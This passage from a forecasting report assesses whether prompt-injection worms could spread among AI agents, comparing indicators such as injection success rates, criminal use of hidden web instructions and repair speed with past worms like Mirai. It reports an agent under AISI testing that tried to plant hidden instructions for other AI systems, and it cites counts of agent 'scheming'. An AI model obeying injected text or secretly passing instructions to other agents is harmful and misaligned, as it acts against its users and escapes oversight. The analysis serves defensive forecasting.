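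No public source gives reliable market shares for agents. The closest figure comes from UK AISI's data, where Claude Code helped write 66% of the tool packages with a detected AI co-author. This measures which agents developers use to build tools, not which agents are running. Concentration was high before the Morris and Melissa worms, but it was also high on MSN Messenger, where no major worm followed. Brand shares would have given no warning of Mirai, because the devices it infected came from many manufacturers and had only their weak passwords in common. Concentration is therefore a better guide to how large an outbreak could be than to when it will come.

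### How often prompt injection succeeds

The success rate of prompt injection is the best measured of the six indicators. It matters because it helps determine whether each infected agent infects more than one other agent.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public contest run by the security company Gray Swan. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to get 13 models to do something harmful, usually while hiding it from the user. About 3% of the attempts worked, with rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Contestants could read the agent's earlier conversation, which real attackers usually can't, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the results as an upper bound for a single exchange. Some attack strategies also worked across several families of models, which is further evidence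 that variety alone offers limited protection.

Newer models have done better. The Decoder reports that no attack on Anthropic's Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. In a separate Gray Swan test that allowed 15 attempts, the attack success rate was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. OpenAI reports a rate of 0.05% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but this covers only direct injections, and a worm would rely on indirect ones hidden in pages, files or messages. OpenAI also reports that its latest models resist more than 97% of indirect attacks on several tests. At a failure rate of 3%, the highest those results allow, an infected agent would need to reach about 33 others to infect one on average.

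A single average can also hide large differences between tasks. VentureBeat reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attack attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen without extra safeguards, 17.8% of attacks succeeded on the first attempt and 78.6% succeeded within 200. Safeguards reduced the 200-attempt figure to 57.1%. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, almost all attacks would succeed within 200 attempts. Some tasks must therefore be much easier to attack than others, and a worm needs only the easy ones.

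These results come mostly from leading commercial models, while AgentWorm succeeded far more often on open-weight ones. The most informative number for a forecast would be the attack success rate for the weakest widely used model. Gray Swan aims to update its contest results every quarter, which would make trends easier to follow.

Past cases suggest giving more weight to a fall in the success rate than to a high level. Major Windows worms became rare after Microsoft changed its update settings in 2004. But npm went a long time before its first major worm, which suggests that a high success rate would have been a poor guide to timing.

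### Ordinary attacks through the same channel

Laboratory tests show which attacks are possible, while thefts and frauds show which ones attackers are trying. Criminals might first use prompt injection to steal from individual victims and only later make an attack that copies itself.

Signs of that first stage have appeared. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency payments. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) describes criminals developing tools for such attacks. The only broad count comes from another security company, Check Point. According to SmarterArticles, Check Point's detections of indirect prompt injection rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to almost 1% of the prompts it observed.

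That increase may not mean a major worm is coming. IMlogic's count of malicious programs on messaging services rose fifteenfold in 2005, and no major worm followed. Detections also rise when a company scans more traffic or improves its scanner, and a detected attack may have failed. On npm, criminals were stealing from developers by 2018, seven years before the Shai-Hulud worm. A count of organisations with confirmed losses would be much more useful, but nobody publishes one.

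### Small or failed worms in the wild

The most obvious warning would be a small worm spreading among real agents, but none is publicly known. SecurityBrief UK reported what may be the closest event, in which an agent that Britain's AI Security Institute was testing tried to plant hidden instructions for other AI systems.

Small worms were a warning sign years before Mirai. Psyb0t was spreading between routers by January 2009, more than seven years earlier, and other device botnets followed. Cabir infected smartphones ten years before XX Shenqi did, and Concept infected Word documents almost four years before Melissa did. The first instant messaging worm appeared in May 2001, but no major one had been confirmed by November 2010.

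Across those four platforms, a total of about 31 years passed between the first small worm and the first major one (or, for messaging, the end of the record). Three major worms in that time implies a risk of about 9% a year, below the 14% average for all platforms after adoption. The difference means little with only three events, and Twitter's first major worm came just 19 months after its first small one. Even so, nothing in the record justifies raising a forecast sharply because one small worm has appeared. The absence of small worms is not very reassuring either, because the first recorded worm on the other four platforms was already a major one.

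The size of the largest outbreak is more informative than the number of outbreaks. Device botnets grew from a claimed 80,000 machines in 2009 to Carna's 420,000 in 2012. Messaging worms had hundreds of variants, but the largest specific claim of infections was about 10,000 computers at one company. Size would still have misled forecasters about phones, where Cabir and Commwarrior variants had reached 115,000 handsets by 2007, seven years before XX Shenqi. For agents, a series of outbreaks, each reaching more owners than the last, would be a stronger sign than many minor incidents.

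### How quickly companies repair flaws or switch agents off

Repair speed covers both how long a known flaw stays open before anyone attacks it and how long an operator takes to stop an attack. The first has been the better indicator. In 2005, Microsoft forced users to update MSN Messenger within days of announcing a flaw, and no major worm followed. Google went years without fully fixing the problem DeMarre had warned about, and then had to stop a major worm.

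The time needed to stop an attack still affects its size. At the pace its author recorded, Samy would have infected more than 100,000 profiles about 16 hours after release. An operator that needs a day to switch off an agent service could be too late to prevent a major worm. Defenders took about four and a half days to contain the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, although that was a break-in by agents rather than a worm spreading among them.

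No company regularly publishes either time for its agents. In December 2025 OpenAI sent a retrained model to all users of its Atlas browser agent after internal testing found a new class of attacks, but did not say how long the repair took. OpenAI also expects that prompt injection will probably never be fully solved, so each repair may cover only the attacks already found. For OpenClaw, the second of these times has no clear value because no one can switch off every copy.

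### What incident reports will add

Large AI developers already have some legal duties to report incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report incidents within 72 hours.

These reports could reveal failed attacks and response times that companies now keep private, but they will probably miss many early signs. SB 53 defines critical incidents mainly as those involving death, injury or catastrophic risk, so a harmless worm like Samy would probably not qualify. The reporting duties apply to developers of large models, but a worm might spread through a volunteer-run framework using someone else's open-weight model. California's annual summaries, due from 2027, will contain only anonymised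 totals. A rise in reported incidents that year could come from the new rules rather than more attacks.

Public databases include a wider range of cases but depend on what victims and journalists disclose. Tech Jack Solutions' *Government-Backed Study Finds AI Agents Ignoring Instructions* describes the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's collection of nearly 700 cases of AI "scheming" between October 2025 and March 2026, a period in which cases increased fivefold. Use was also growing quickly, and the number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February, according to Anthropic. The increase in cases therefore does not show a fivefold rise in the rate of misbehaviour, although the article's headline treats it as one. The collection also covers all kinds of misbehaviour, so its total cannot be used as a count of prompt injections or worms.

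### Present values and what would change a forecast

The size of outbreaks and whether known flaws are fixed before an attack deserve the most weight, because they best separate Mirai from the messaging worms. The other indicators mainly show how much damage a worm could do if someone released one.

| Indicator | Latest public value | Raise the forecast if | Lower the forecast if |
|---|---|---|---|
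| Agents that read strangers' text and act without approval | No full count; Claude Code runs without approvals in 20% to over 40% of sessions, depending on the user's experience | A popular email or chat assistant starts answering strangers without approval | Popular assistants require approval before sending |
| Concentration | No reliable market shares | Most agents share one framework with weak default settings | The leading frameworks turn on sandboxes by default |
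| Success of prompt injection | 2.0% within 15 attempts for Opus 5; 40% to 84% for AgentWorm on five open-weight models | A new attack works on several widely used models | Rates also fall to a few per cent on popular open-weight models |
| Ordinary attacks | Check Point's detections up fivefold from March to May 2026 | Many organisations confirm losses | Confirmed losses fall while use grows |
| Small worms in the wild | None publicly known | Successive outbreaks reach more owners | Outbreaks stay small for several years of wide use |
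| Speed of repair and shutdown | No regular figures | Companies leave a publicly known flaw open for months | Repairs reach nearly all users within days, before an attack |
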